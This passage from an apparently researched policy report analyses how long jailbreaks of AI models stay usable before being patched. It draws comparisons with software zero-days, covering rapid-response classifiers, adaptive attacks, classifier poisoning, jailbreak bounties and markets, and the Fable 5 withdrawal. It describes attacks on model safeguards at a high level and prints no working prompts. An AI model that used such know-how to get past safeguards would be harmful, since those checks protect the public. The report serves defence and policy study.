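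Most of that protection remained when the updates stopped. In a separate run with another model, GLM-5.2, the attacker succeeded 23.4% of the time with no defence. The rate was 13.4% when the team froze the rules after the first 100 forbidden requests, and 9.4% when the rules kept growing. A good patch can therefore block attacks that its developer has not yet seen, and further patches block more.

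The system also made the remaining jailbreaks take more attempts. In one series of 100 forbidden requests, the stronger attacker obtained 98 answers without a defence, typically after three rounds of revision. With the defence running, it obtained ten, typically after eleven or twelve rounds. The first few of these came before the system had any rules to apply, and for some weapons projects those few might be enough.

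These results also depend on almost perfect conditions for the defender. The judge examined every conversation as soon as it ended, so only the judge's own mistakes could delay detection. Le and colleagues warn that the rules may not cover attacks that differ greatly from earlier ones.

Other work finds the same alternation between attacker and defender. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes a system that writes its own defences against prompt injection. An attacker had up to five attempts to revise each of 113 blocked attacks. In 50 cases no revision could work, because the attack had to contain text that the new rules recognised. In the remaining cases, attackers could find temporary gaps, which later updates quickly closed. *NetGuise* (2026) reports a similar contest over internet censorship, where the defender is a censor's traffic classifier. After the censor retrained the classifier, the success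 rate of one fixed method of disguise fell from 18.4% to 8.2%, but a method that retrained against the new classifier found new gaps.

Classifiers also take much longer to adapt to some jailbreaks than to others. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a standard classifier needed a median of four update steps to adapt to a new jailbreak, but 44 for the hardest. The paper's own system adapted faster. So a developer's average patch time, like its average window, is a poor guide to the slowest cases.

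### Breaches and repairs in an online game

In laboratory tests, researchers have to guess how attackers will react to a repair. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied what people did in Tensor Trust, an online game about prompt injection. Each player protects a virtual bank account by writing instructions for a language model, and tries to break into other accounts by sending text to the models guarding them. A player who loses money can read the attack that worked and rewrite the instructions. The data cover 563,349 attacks between June 2023 and February 2024, mostly against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

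Chen and colleagues grouped attacks with similar wording into families. When an owner changed the defence within a week of a break-in, attacks from the same family succeeded 52% of the time between the break-in and the change, and 22% of the time afterwards. The same families succeeded against other defenders 25% of the time in the earlier period and 26% in the later one, so the attacks had not simply stopped working. Where the owner changed nothing, attacks from the family that had broken in kept succeeding 55% of the time.

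The 52% and the 22% come from different accounts, so comparing them directly is risky. For 203 break-ins, the data include attacks on both the target and other defenders, before and after the target changed its defence. Across these, the attackers' success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the target than against the others (95% interval 13.3 to 36.2). Players chose when to change their defences and attackers chose whether to return, so factors other than the change may explain some of the difference.

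The patches worked, but they mostly brought a weak defence up to the standard of the others. At a 22% success rate per attempt, an attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once within 13 independent attempts. Even the exact text that caused the original jailbreak still worked 36% of the time after the patch, down from 86%.

How well a patch appears to hold depends on how much an attack can change and still count as the same one. Chen and colleagues found a relative fall in success of 47.4 points for identical text, 37.8 for very close variants, 24.5 under their main definition and 16.5 when they allowed looser resemblance. In RapidResponseBench, results were also better on the original attacks than on altered ones. Chen and colleagues' study doesn't measure attacks reworded more than its definitions allow, so it provides little evidence about attackers who respond to a patch with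 a new technique.

The figures themselves should not carry over to jailbreaks of commercial models. The game's defenders were volunteers, and 91% of their changes were rewritten instructions, whereas a developer can retrain a classifier on thousands of examples and test it before release. Today's models are also far more capable than those of 2023, which could help attackers or defenders. The players fought over virtual money and risked no ban or prosecution, so they had much less to lose by retrying than someone seeking help with a weapon would.

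The game gave players an advantage over an AI developer by showing them every attack and whether it had worked. Even so, the owner returned within a week after only 27% of break-ins. Of those who returned, 78% had changed the defence by the end of the week. An AI company has staff to respond, but it often has to discover for itself that a break-in happened.

The game also shows how a successful attack spreads. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against someone else within a week in 10% of cases, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached the player. A repair protected only the player who made it, whereas a developer who patches a hosted model protects all of that model's users at once. The jailbreak may still work on a competitor's model, though. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether defenders can repair a weakness from a description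 of the technique, without the full text of the attack. If they can, an AI company could warn others about a jailbreak without giving them a working copy.

### The cost in false alarms

A developer can make almost any patch hold by blocking enough harmless requests. A low attack success rate therefore means little without the accompanying false-alarm rate. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests jailbreak detectors with false alarms limited to 5% and 1% of harmless requests. It describes the 1% limit as closer to real use because false alarms take up analysts' time. Even a 1% rate would wrongly block 30 million of the three billion monthly requests in the earlier example.

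Peng and colleagues accounted for this by adjusting the retrained classifier to keep roughly its original refusal rate. Refusals rose only slightly when they tested it on ordinary chatbot conversations. But they had trained it on harmless requests from the same collection, and they acknowledge that this probably explains part of the small increase. Ordinary conversations also contain few questions about laboratory work, so the average refusal rate would hardly change even if a patch blocked most legitimate chemistry questions.

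*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that an early demonstration version of Anthropic's classifiers refused 99.92% of a set of apparently harmless questions about making organic compounds. On a standard set of chemistry questions, Sharma and colleagues had measured a refusal rate of 26.05%. Anthropic built its later classifiers to refuse much less. But a patch made in a hurry could also refuse too many harmless questions in one field, and the developer would miss this if it tested the patch only on general traffic.

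The self-updating rules of Le and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. On one set of harmless tasks, 14 rules learned from attacks raised wrongful refusals from zero to 5.1%. Some of the tasks had a legitimate purpose but included steps that looked harmful on their own. When the system kept learning during these tasks, it sometimes misclassified them as attacks and wrote rules that blocked similar harmless work.

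A developer facing a dangerous jailbreak may reasonably accept extra false alarms for a few days, as Anthropic did with its June patch for Fable 5, and narrow the block later. This is much easier to justify for biological weapons than for spam. The false alarms affect biologists and chemists, some of whom may move to a model with weaker safeguards.

Attackers can also try to exploit the patching process. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders could corrupt a classifier's training through the jailbreaks a developer collects. With at most 1% of the training data corrupted, the classifier wrongly blocked up to 100% of targeted harmless requests, or missed up to 96% of harmful ones. They tested a classifier published by Meta, not a company's live system. A developer can reduce this risk by checking new examples before training on them, and *CAITLYN* requires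 a human expert to review any defence before other users receive it. Each check delays the patch, which leaves the jailbreak usable for longer.

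## What software zero-days teach about patch windows

An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private has no reason to tell anyone how long it worked. Software security has the same problem with *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. Researchers have nevertheless found ways to measure how long these flaws stay secret. Outsiders can rarely establish when the maker learned of a flaw, so studies usually count it as a zero-day if attackers used it before its public disclosure or before a patch came out.

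Attackers can exploit a software flaw during two periods. The *secret window* runs from the first attack until someone makes the flaw public. The *installation window* runs from the release of a patch until every user has installed it, which can take years. For example, Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before patches came out in late July 2025, and three more did so afterwards.

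### How long the secret lasts

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied attacks that happened before anyone knew to look for them. They used a log kept by the antivirus company Symantec, which recorded the programs that consenting customers downloaded, whether harmless or not. The log covered 11 million computers and began in February 2008. After a flaw became public and Symantec identified malicious files that exploited it, Bilge and Dumitras searched the log for the first appearance of those files.

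The study found 18 zero-days, 11 of which nobody had previously reported as zero-days. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a reported average of 312 days and a median of eight months. The start and disclosure dates listed in the paper give a longer average of about 360 days. The real durations may be longer, because some attacks could have begun before the log did. The method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts knew about, and it could not find any flaw that had never become public.

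For four of the flaws, public databases listed a date on which an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) became publicly available. Each date was within a day of the disclosure, but attackers had already been using exploits for those flaws for 8 to 30 months.

Attacks on 15 of the 18 zero-days reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, and the median was 14. But heavy use did not always expose a flaw quickly. Attacks on one Windows flaw, which the Stuxnet worm also exploited, reached 1.5 million computers over more than two years before the flaw was disclosed.

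Bilge and Dumitras found that attacks on a flaw rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000 after disclosure. The comparison is rough because they counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. It still suggests that most attacks come after a flaw is made public, and that before then only a few attackers use it, against chosen targets.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) measured secrecy from the attacker's side, as the time between a private group of exploit developers finding a flaw and an outsider finding and disclosing the same one. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had obtained data on more than 200 exploits from the group, which the report calls BUSBY. Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended in 2016, so Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the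 end of a trial.

The 127 exploits lasted an estimated 6.9 years on average, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 8.8. A quarter lasted a year and a half or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the software it affected reliably predicted how long an exploit would last. Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

Ablon and Bogart also estimate how often outsiders rediscover a secret flaw. For a stockpile of zero-days, the median rate across successive periods was 5.76% in a year and 0.87% in 90 days. A median reveals little about the periods in which outsiders found many flaws at once. If the risk were constant, an average life of 6.9 years would mean that outsiders expose about 13.5% of exploits in a year, more than twice the reported rate. The survival analysis used a different selection of exploits, which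 may explain part of the gap. A defender should therefore treat 5.76% as one estimate among several. Earlier estimates that Ablon and Bogart cite range from 0.08% for well-tested software to about 10%.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and may be unusual. The dataset also records only when a flaw becomes public, but critics of government stockpiles worry more about hostile agencies finding the same flaw in secret. Two attackers could likewise hold the same jailbreak without any record of it.

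Newer figures show that zero-days remain common. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. These Google counts include only attacks that were detected and disclosed.

*M-Trends 2026*, a report from Google's incident-response business, Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), estimates that the average time to exploit a flaw in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning a week before the patch came out. According to Help Net Security, the average in 2018 was 63 days after the patch. The new figure does not show that most exploitation starts before the patch. If attackers exploited nine flaws ten days after their patches and a tenth 160 days before its patch, the average would also be minus seven.

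### The market for secret flaws

Ablon and Bogart describe three groups of buyers. Software makers pay for reports of flaws so they can fix them. Governments and their contractors buy working exploits on a "grey" market, and criminals buy them on a black market. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days. Of these, 18 were probably or certainly exploited by commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spying tools, or their clients. For the first time in Google's records, these vendors accounted for more zero-days than traditional state espionage groups. Criminals seeking money used nine.

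An exploit costs much less to make than it sells for. Ablon and Bogart estimated from salaries and typical working times that each one takes about $30,000 of labour, not counting failed searches. Most exploits on the grey market sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for up to $300,000. Ablon and Bogart attribute most of the price to an exploit's usefulness and scarcity. A rising price may therefore mean that a product has become harder to break, or only that more people want to break it. Public prices are also unreliable, because brokers often exaggerate them to influence the market.

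The owner of a valuable exploit has a reason to use it sparingly, since every use might expose it. An intelligence agency that wants access to a few people can do this, but criminals who need many victims cannot, and may prefer to use the exploit everywhere at once before the patch arrives.

In 2025, a group claiming a link to the CL0P extortion brand exploited flaws in Oracle's business software. According to Charrier and colleagues, the exploitation began weeks before a patch was available. The group sent extortion emails to executives in late September, after months of intrusions.

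### Who buys jailbreaks, and for how much

The evidence that people use and teach jailbreaks is clearer than the evidence that they sell them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks and that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. These reports show demand for jailbreaks, but not that people buy and sell them. Anthropic has warned that researchers without a well-paid legitimate channel might sell jailbreaks on a black market, and it takes the possibility seriously enough to pay firms to watch such markets. These precautions do not show how many jailbreaks are sold.

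Bounties give some idea of what jailbreaks are worth to developers. The software prices in the table come from Ablon and Bogart and are about ten years old.

| What the buyer gets | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a software flaw through a bounty platform | Software makers | $300 to $650 on average |
| Report of a serious flaw in an Apple product | Apple | Up to $200,000 |
| Working exploit | Governments and contractors | Usually $50,000 to $100,000 |
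| Working exploit for Adobe Flash | Criminals | $30,000 to $50,000 |
| Universal CBRN jailbreak | Anthropic, 2025 | $1,500 to $26,000 |
| Jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards | Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing |

Anthropic's top reward is far above the average software bounty but below the usual grey-market price of an exploit. That may be reasonable if jailbreaks take less work to find than software exploits or stop working sooner. For instance, one automated search by Davies and colleagues cost $330 to run, although the method took months to develop. A reward has to compete with what an attacker would pay, and a state agency could easily pay more than $26,000. Many researchers would still take the lower reward, because it is legal and they don't want to help a weapons programme.

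Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer should sometimes buy jailbreaks on the black market. Their hypothetical company offers rewards for reported jailbreaks and also buys them from criminals whenever the price is below what a novice attacker might conceivably spend. The paper's novices have less than $30,000, so the company would buy any jailbreak cheaper than that and use it to retrain its model and classifiers.

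If a seller has sold the same jailbreak to ten customers, the developer can end all ten customers' use of it by buying it once and patching it. The developer could also use the market price to check its own safety tests. If red-teamers need 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak but a novice can buy one for $500, the tests overstate how much effort an attacker needs.

But such purchases might encourage people to produce more jailbreaks, since the company would reliably pay up to $30,000 for them. A seller could also hold back variants and sell one after each patch. The price limit suits only the novices in the paper's model, because a well-funded group could pay more, or find its own jailbreak and never sell it.

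### Reporting a jailbreak

Buying jailbreaks from criminals would matter less if more of the people who find them reported them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that current arrangements discourage reporting. They say OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. To report a CBRN jailbreak to either company, a researcher must be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Anthropic then grades the report against criteria the researcher cannot see.

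The agreements can also delay patches at other companies. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a researcher who reports it to one may not be free to warn the others. Those companies then have to find it themselves, which lengthens their detection lag.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI offer less, since they exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address of SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. The essay suggests that some companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a record of a known danger could be used against them in court. This motive is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

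Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5's cyber safeguards lets anyone report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar programmes for CBRN and other dangers, paid and open all year. They accept that researchers should keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but would let them describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want companies to publish their grading criteria and share more jailbreaks with each other.

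For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would take reports from outside researchers, grade them, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The finder would keep the jailbreak secret for a limited period while the developers fixed it, then receive credit and a payment. They model it on CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though it works only if developers choose to respond.

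Google takes the opposing view that programmes for disclosing jailbreaks are not the right solution, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The benchmark by Peng and colleagues supports this, but Google is right that a patch for one jailbreak does not repair the weakness behind it. That is still a poor reason to refuse reports, because even a temporary patch can interrupt a misuse project that needs months of help from a model. Google's thumbs-down button also gives users no way to describe the jailbreak method.

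Both essayists find jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so they know the system well but would also benefit from the changes. They don't discuss their proposal's security risk. Charrier and colleagues report that Chinese state-linked hackers targeted technology companies' internal documents in 2025, potentially including source code, which could help them find new zero-days. A clearinghouse that held working jailbreaks for every leading model would be an attractive target for similar theft.

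The secrecy period would also be harder to set than for a single company. A developer with a fast process might patch within days, but publishing then would still endanger users of a slower competitor's model. Bilge and Dumitras found a large rise in attacks after disclosure, which is a reason to wait for the slowest important developer. But if that developer never responds, waiting indefinitely would keep everyone else from learning about the danger.

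### How far the comparison goes

The clearest advantage of a hosted model is that one patch covers every user, so there is no installation window. When a software maker releases a patch, millions of users then have to install it. Bilge and Dumitras cite research in which the typical Windows user had to manage 14 separate update systems. An open-weight model is closer to abandoned software, whose flaws Ablon and Bogart call "immortal" because the maker no longer issues updates.

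Central patching removes the period after disclosure when many people have copied the exploit and most software attacks happen, so it mainly reduces scaled misuse. Someone seeking help with a weapon would operate before disclosure, while the exploit is still secret and its few users choose their targets. Central patching shortens that earlier period only if the developer learns of the jailbreak.

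AI developers should be better placed than software makers to learn that an attack is under way. An attack on ordinary software happens on the victim's computer, where the software's maker often sees nothing. Bilge and Dumitras relied on records that an antivirus company's customers had agreed to share, whereas every use of a jailbreak on a hosted model passes through the developer's own servers. This is a strong reason to expect jailbreaks to stay secret for less time, but server access helps less when the attacker sends few requests or the jailbreak also evades the monitor.

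Patching a model also ends an attacker's access more completely than patching software does. Someone who enters a network through a zero-day can install other software and stay after the patch. Kutscher describes one such program, BRICKSTORM, that can survive the usual clean-up and has remained in networks for nearly 400 days. Someone who only asks a jailbroken model questions has no comparable foothold, because the help stops when the patch works. If an agent has already used the model to break into a network, however, the intrusion may continue without the model.

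Software makers can often find and correct the faulty code behind a flaw, but a jailbreak has no single faulty line, so reworded versions may still work after a patch. The difference is one of degree, because a software patch can also leave nearby flaws undiscovered. Ablon and Bogart found 24 BUSBY exploits that used flaws very close in the code to ones outsiders had disclosed. Nine of them remained secret after the neighbouring flaw was patched. One BUSBY developer found an exploitable flaw by studying a public notice about another. Disclosure can also help defenders find related flaws. After Stuxnet drew attention to flaws in how computers handle fonts, so many researchers looked for similar ones that they nearly eliminated the class.

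The comparison holds best for what the attacker has already obtained. Oracle's patch could not return the data that the extortionists had stolen, and patching a model cannot take back an answer it has already given. A website's owner can at least replace a leaked encryption key, which makes the stolen copy useless for future access. An AI developer has no similar remedy for a correct technical answer, which remains useful unless the attacker lacks something else that the project needs.

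### Would someone else find the same jailbreak?

If private jailbreaks lasted as long as software zero-days, rapid response would fail even against slow attacks. The table uses the software figures in the formula from the earlier worked example, with the example's other assumptions unchanged.

| Average time before discovery | 30-day attack finishes | 120-day attack finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days, as in the worked example | 1.6% | Almost never |
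| 312 days, the average zero-day attack in 2008–2011 | 91% | 68% |
| 6.9 years, the average life of a BUSBY exploit | 99% | 95% |

Jailbreaks probably don't last as long as software exploits, so the last two rows are a warning rather than a forecast. This is partly because the developer sees the traffic and partly because models change so often. A software exploit can stop working when a programmer rewrites the code around it for an unrelated reason. One team of exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that it was happy for an exploit to stop working this way after 18 months, because it could then sell its customers a new one. AI developers replace models and retrain classifiers more often than every 18 months, which may break a jailbreak nobody has reported. But some jailbreaks carry over to the next model, and a weapons project that needs four months could finish before the next change.

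It is much less clear how likely another person is to find the same jailbreak. Research by one of the two essayists found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested by combining simple public techniques. If attackers and hobbyists both start from those techniques, they should often find the same jailbreaks. But if hundreds of combinations work, two people could well find different ones, and patching one would leave the others working unless the combinations share a feature the classifier can learn.

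Rediscovery rates also depend on how people search. Ablon and Bogart suggest that rediscovery was rare in their data because private exploit developers look for different flaws from public bug hunters and use different tools. A state-funded team that runs automated searches and a hobbyist who writes prompts by hand could differ in the same way. A high rediscovery rate among hobbyists would then be weak evidence about how often the jailbreaks that worry developers most are rediscovered.

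Developers could measure the overlap by having independent teams test the same model at the same time. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches. If one team finds n₁ jailbreaks, another finds n₂, and m appear in both lists, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

If two teams each find 20 jailbreaks and 16 are in common, there are probably about 25 in total, and the teams have found most of them. If only four are in common, the estimate rises to 100, and most are still unknown. This estimate assumes that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. In practice both teams would find the easy ones first, so the estimate would usually be too low. The teams would also need to agree on when two differently worded prompts count as the same jailbreak.

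Overlap between test teams still would not show how long attackers keep a jailbreak secret. To measure that, a developer would need to record when each jailbreak was first used, when staff noticed it, when a working patch went live, and whether anyone else had found it independently. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would publish how often people report jailbreaks and how long each developer takes to fix them. Those figures would include the time taken to patch a jailbreak but not the time taken to notice it, which is probably longer for a private jailbreak.

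Only the developer's stored traffic can show the date of first use. Bilge and Dumitras could measure attacks that stayed secret for up to 30 months because Symantec had kept about four years of records, including files that nobody suspected at the time. Kutscher warns that even the usual 90 days of network logs are not enough to trace long intrusions. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 leaves even less to search when the monitor has flagged nothing.

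## Rating severity and withdrawing access: the Fable 5 case

A developer that has no patch for a known jailbreak can still stop it by withdrawing the model. It can switch off a hosted model within hours, so attackers can exploit the jailbreak for little longer than it takes to detect. But legitimate users also lose access to the model.

The table shows what withdrawal adds in the earlier worked example, where the detection lag averages seven days. It treats the withdrawal as instant.

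| Time needed for a patch | 2-day attack finishes, model left on | 2-day attack finishes, model withdrawn | 30-day attack finishes, model left on | 30-day attack finishes, model withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 87% | 75% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 10 days | 100% | 75% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| 30 days | 100% | 75% | 100% | 1.4% |

Withdrawing access adds little when a patch takes a day. It helps most against a slow attack when the jailbreak exploits a fundamental weakness that would take weeks or months to fix. Even with withdrawal, three in four attacks that take two days finish.

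Whether withdrawal is worth the cost depends on how much harm the attack could do. If 100 million users would each pay $1 a day to avoid falling back on a weaker model, a ten-day withdrawal costs them $1 billion. With one attacker and $10 billion of damage, as in the earlier example, withdrawal lowers the expected harm from the two-day attack by only $25 million. If the attack could do $1 trillion of damage, the reduction would be $2.5 billion and withdrawal would be worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer has to judge how severe a jailbreak is before deciding whether to withdraw access for everyone. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about such a judgement in June 2026.

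### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The same day, it gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted organisations that work on cyber defence. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

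Researchers at Amazon then found that they could prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the finding reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

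The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The cut-off came nine hours after the 1 p.m. call, which is faster than most patches, but an AI agent could have completed an intrusion in that time.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that what still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. That figure does not show how well the classifier handles altered versions of the technique. Blocked requests, including the extra false alarms in routine coding, go to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

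Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, stress-tested the new classifier before Anthropic deployed it. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Users went without Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, about twice the upper end of Anthropic's estimate for an ordinary classifier fix. Negotiation probably contributed to the delay as much as engineering did, since the company's staff met officials almost every day.

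### Two accounts of one jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He wrote that a "highly credible" partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration reluctantly imposed the control when Amodei refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's handling of the concern.

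The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also writes that Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) adds that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model, and describes the severity as contested.

On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

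If those tests are right, an attacker would have gained nothing from the particular answers in the report. The tests do not show whether the same technique would have helped with harder flaws that only the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can find. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposes an experiment to settle this. It would use real, unpatched code in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who do not know where the flaw is would attack the code with Fable 5 and the reported technique, and their results would be compared with those of people using the other two models. Mowshowitz expects the experiment to show no uplift.

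Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the finding because it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Earlier in the year, the government had quarrelled with Anthropic over military uses of its models and put the company on a national security blacklist. Officials may also have had other reasons for the order. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects the decision to a suspicion that an outside organisation had gained access to Mythos. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the government would treat a jailbreak if that were its only concern.

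Anthropic had a reasonable argument against rushing out a patch for something it considered harmless, because a patch blocks legitimate work. But it was asking officials to accept its judgement of the danger, which they could hardly check in an afternoon. If Anthropic's source is right, the officials made checking harder by demanding a shutdown within 90 minutes and giving no details of the threat.

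The dispute began only because someone had reported the jailbreak. It shows how quickly a company and a government can act on a known technique, but not how soon either would notice one that an attacker used in secret. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it did not say whether anyone else had used the technique before 12 June. Even with 30 days of stored logs, such people would be hard to find, because programmers constantly ask models to find and fix flaws in their code.

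### Withdrawing less than the whole model

The suspension also hurt people who defend computer systems. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Mowshowitz points out that the order also shut out the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had come closer than the bounty hunters to a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which made it one of the teams best able to test a fix.

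Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that members of Project Glasswing verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities in their own systems with the help of Mythos models between April and July 2026, or about 1,000 a day. The suspension may not have stopped all of this work, because it did not affect Anthropic's older models.

CNAS recommends matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak. In order of increasing severity, the options for the model itself are to patch the jailbreak, change the safeguards more broadly, limit access to people with verified identities, or cut off public access. The government can also protect the likely targets, for instance by helping to secure systems threatened by the newly unblocked capability.

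A developer could withdraw just one capability by sending every cybersecurity request to a weaker model. This would have left most Fable 5 users unaffected, but it requires a classifier that recognises such requests. A jailbreak that disguises the subject of a request could get past that classifier too. Closing the whole model to unverified users avoids this problem, but the public loses much more access.

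In October 2026 Anthropic widened a programme that could make partial withdrawal easier. It gives verified security professionals one of three levels of access, depending on their work. The company tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage cyber operations, five times each. For users outside the programme, its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the basic level for defenders, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. At the level for authorised attack simulations, they blocked none and the model completed 34. In a future incident, Anthropic could restrict the public further while a power company's security staff kept working. The remaining danger would be an attacker who worked inside a verified organisation or had stolen one of its passwords.

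Anthropic has also loosened its limits since June. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, it said the new model's cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false alarms, partly because users could now search for software vulnerabilities. The safeguards still block exploit writing. Less than three months after the suspension, the company was allowing most of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to do. That fits its claim that the finding was minor, although Anthropic set the new limits itself.

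### A scale from 0 to 4

In early July Anthropic published a draft of the severity scale it had lacked during the dispute. It developed the *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale with Glasswing partners, including Amazon. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

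Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores. The table lists these axes beside the four that CNAS proposed a week earlier.

| Axis in Anthropic's draft | What it measures | Nearest axis in CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available | Unlocks |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works on | Universality, which also covers subjects outside cybersecurity |
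| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with language models an attack requires | None |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Diffusion |
| None | Whether it works for one exchange, a conversation or a long task by an agent | Depth |

CNAS's depth axis helps predict how much an attacker can do before a jailbreak is patched. A technique that works only for single exchanges may yield a fact, while one that works throughout an agent's task could allow a whole intrusion in one session. CNAS gives no formula for combining the axes. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge the risk, so that the developer does not assess its own product.

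Under Anthropic's draft, scoring stops if a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however broad or easy to find it is. The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell then would have scored well above zero, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

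The Amazon jailbreak would probably also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Officials who thought the technique could unblock more than the report contained would have given it a higher score. The scale would have narrowed that disagreement to capability gain, though not settled it. An experiment like Mowshowitz's could measure that gain.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a reasonable way to estimate uplift. However, if several companies' models share a weakness, each company can cite the others' models and score its own jailbreak at zero. The attacker then keeps the capability until every company fixes the weakness.

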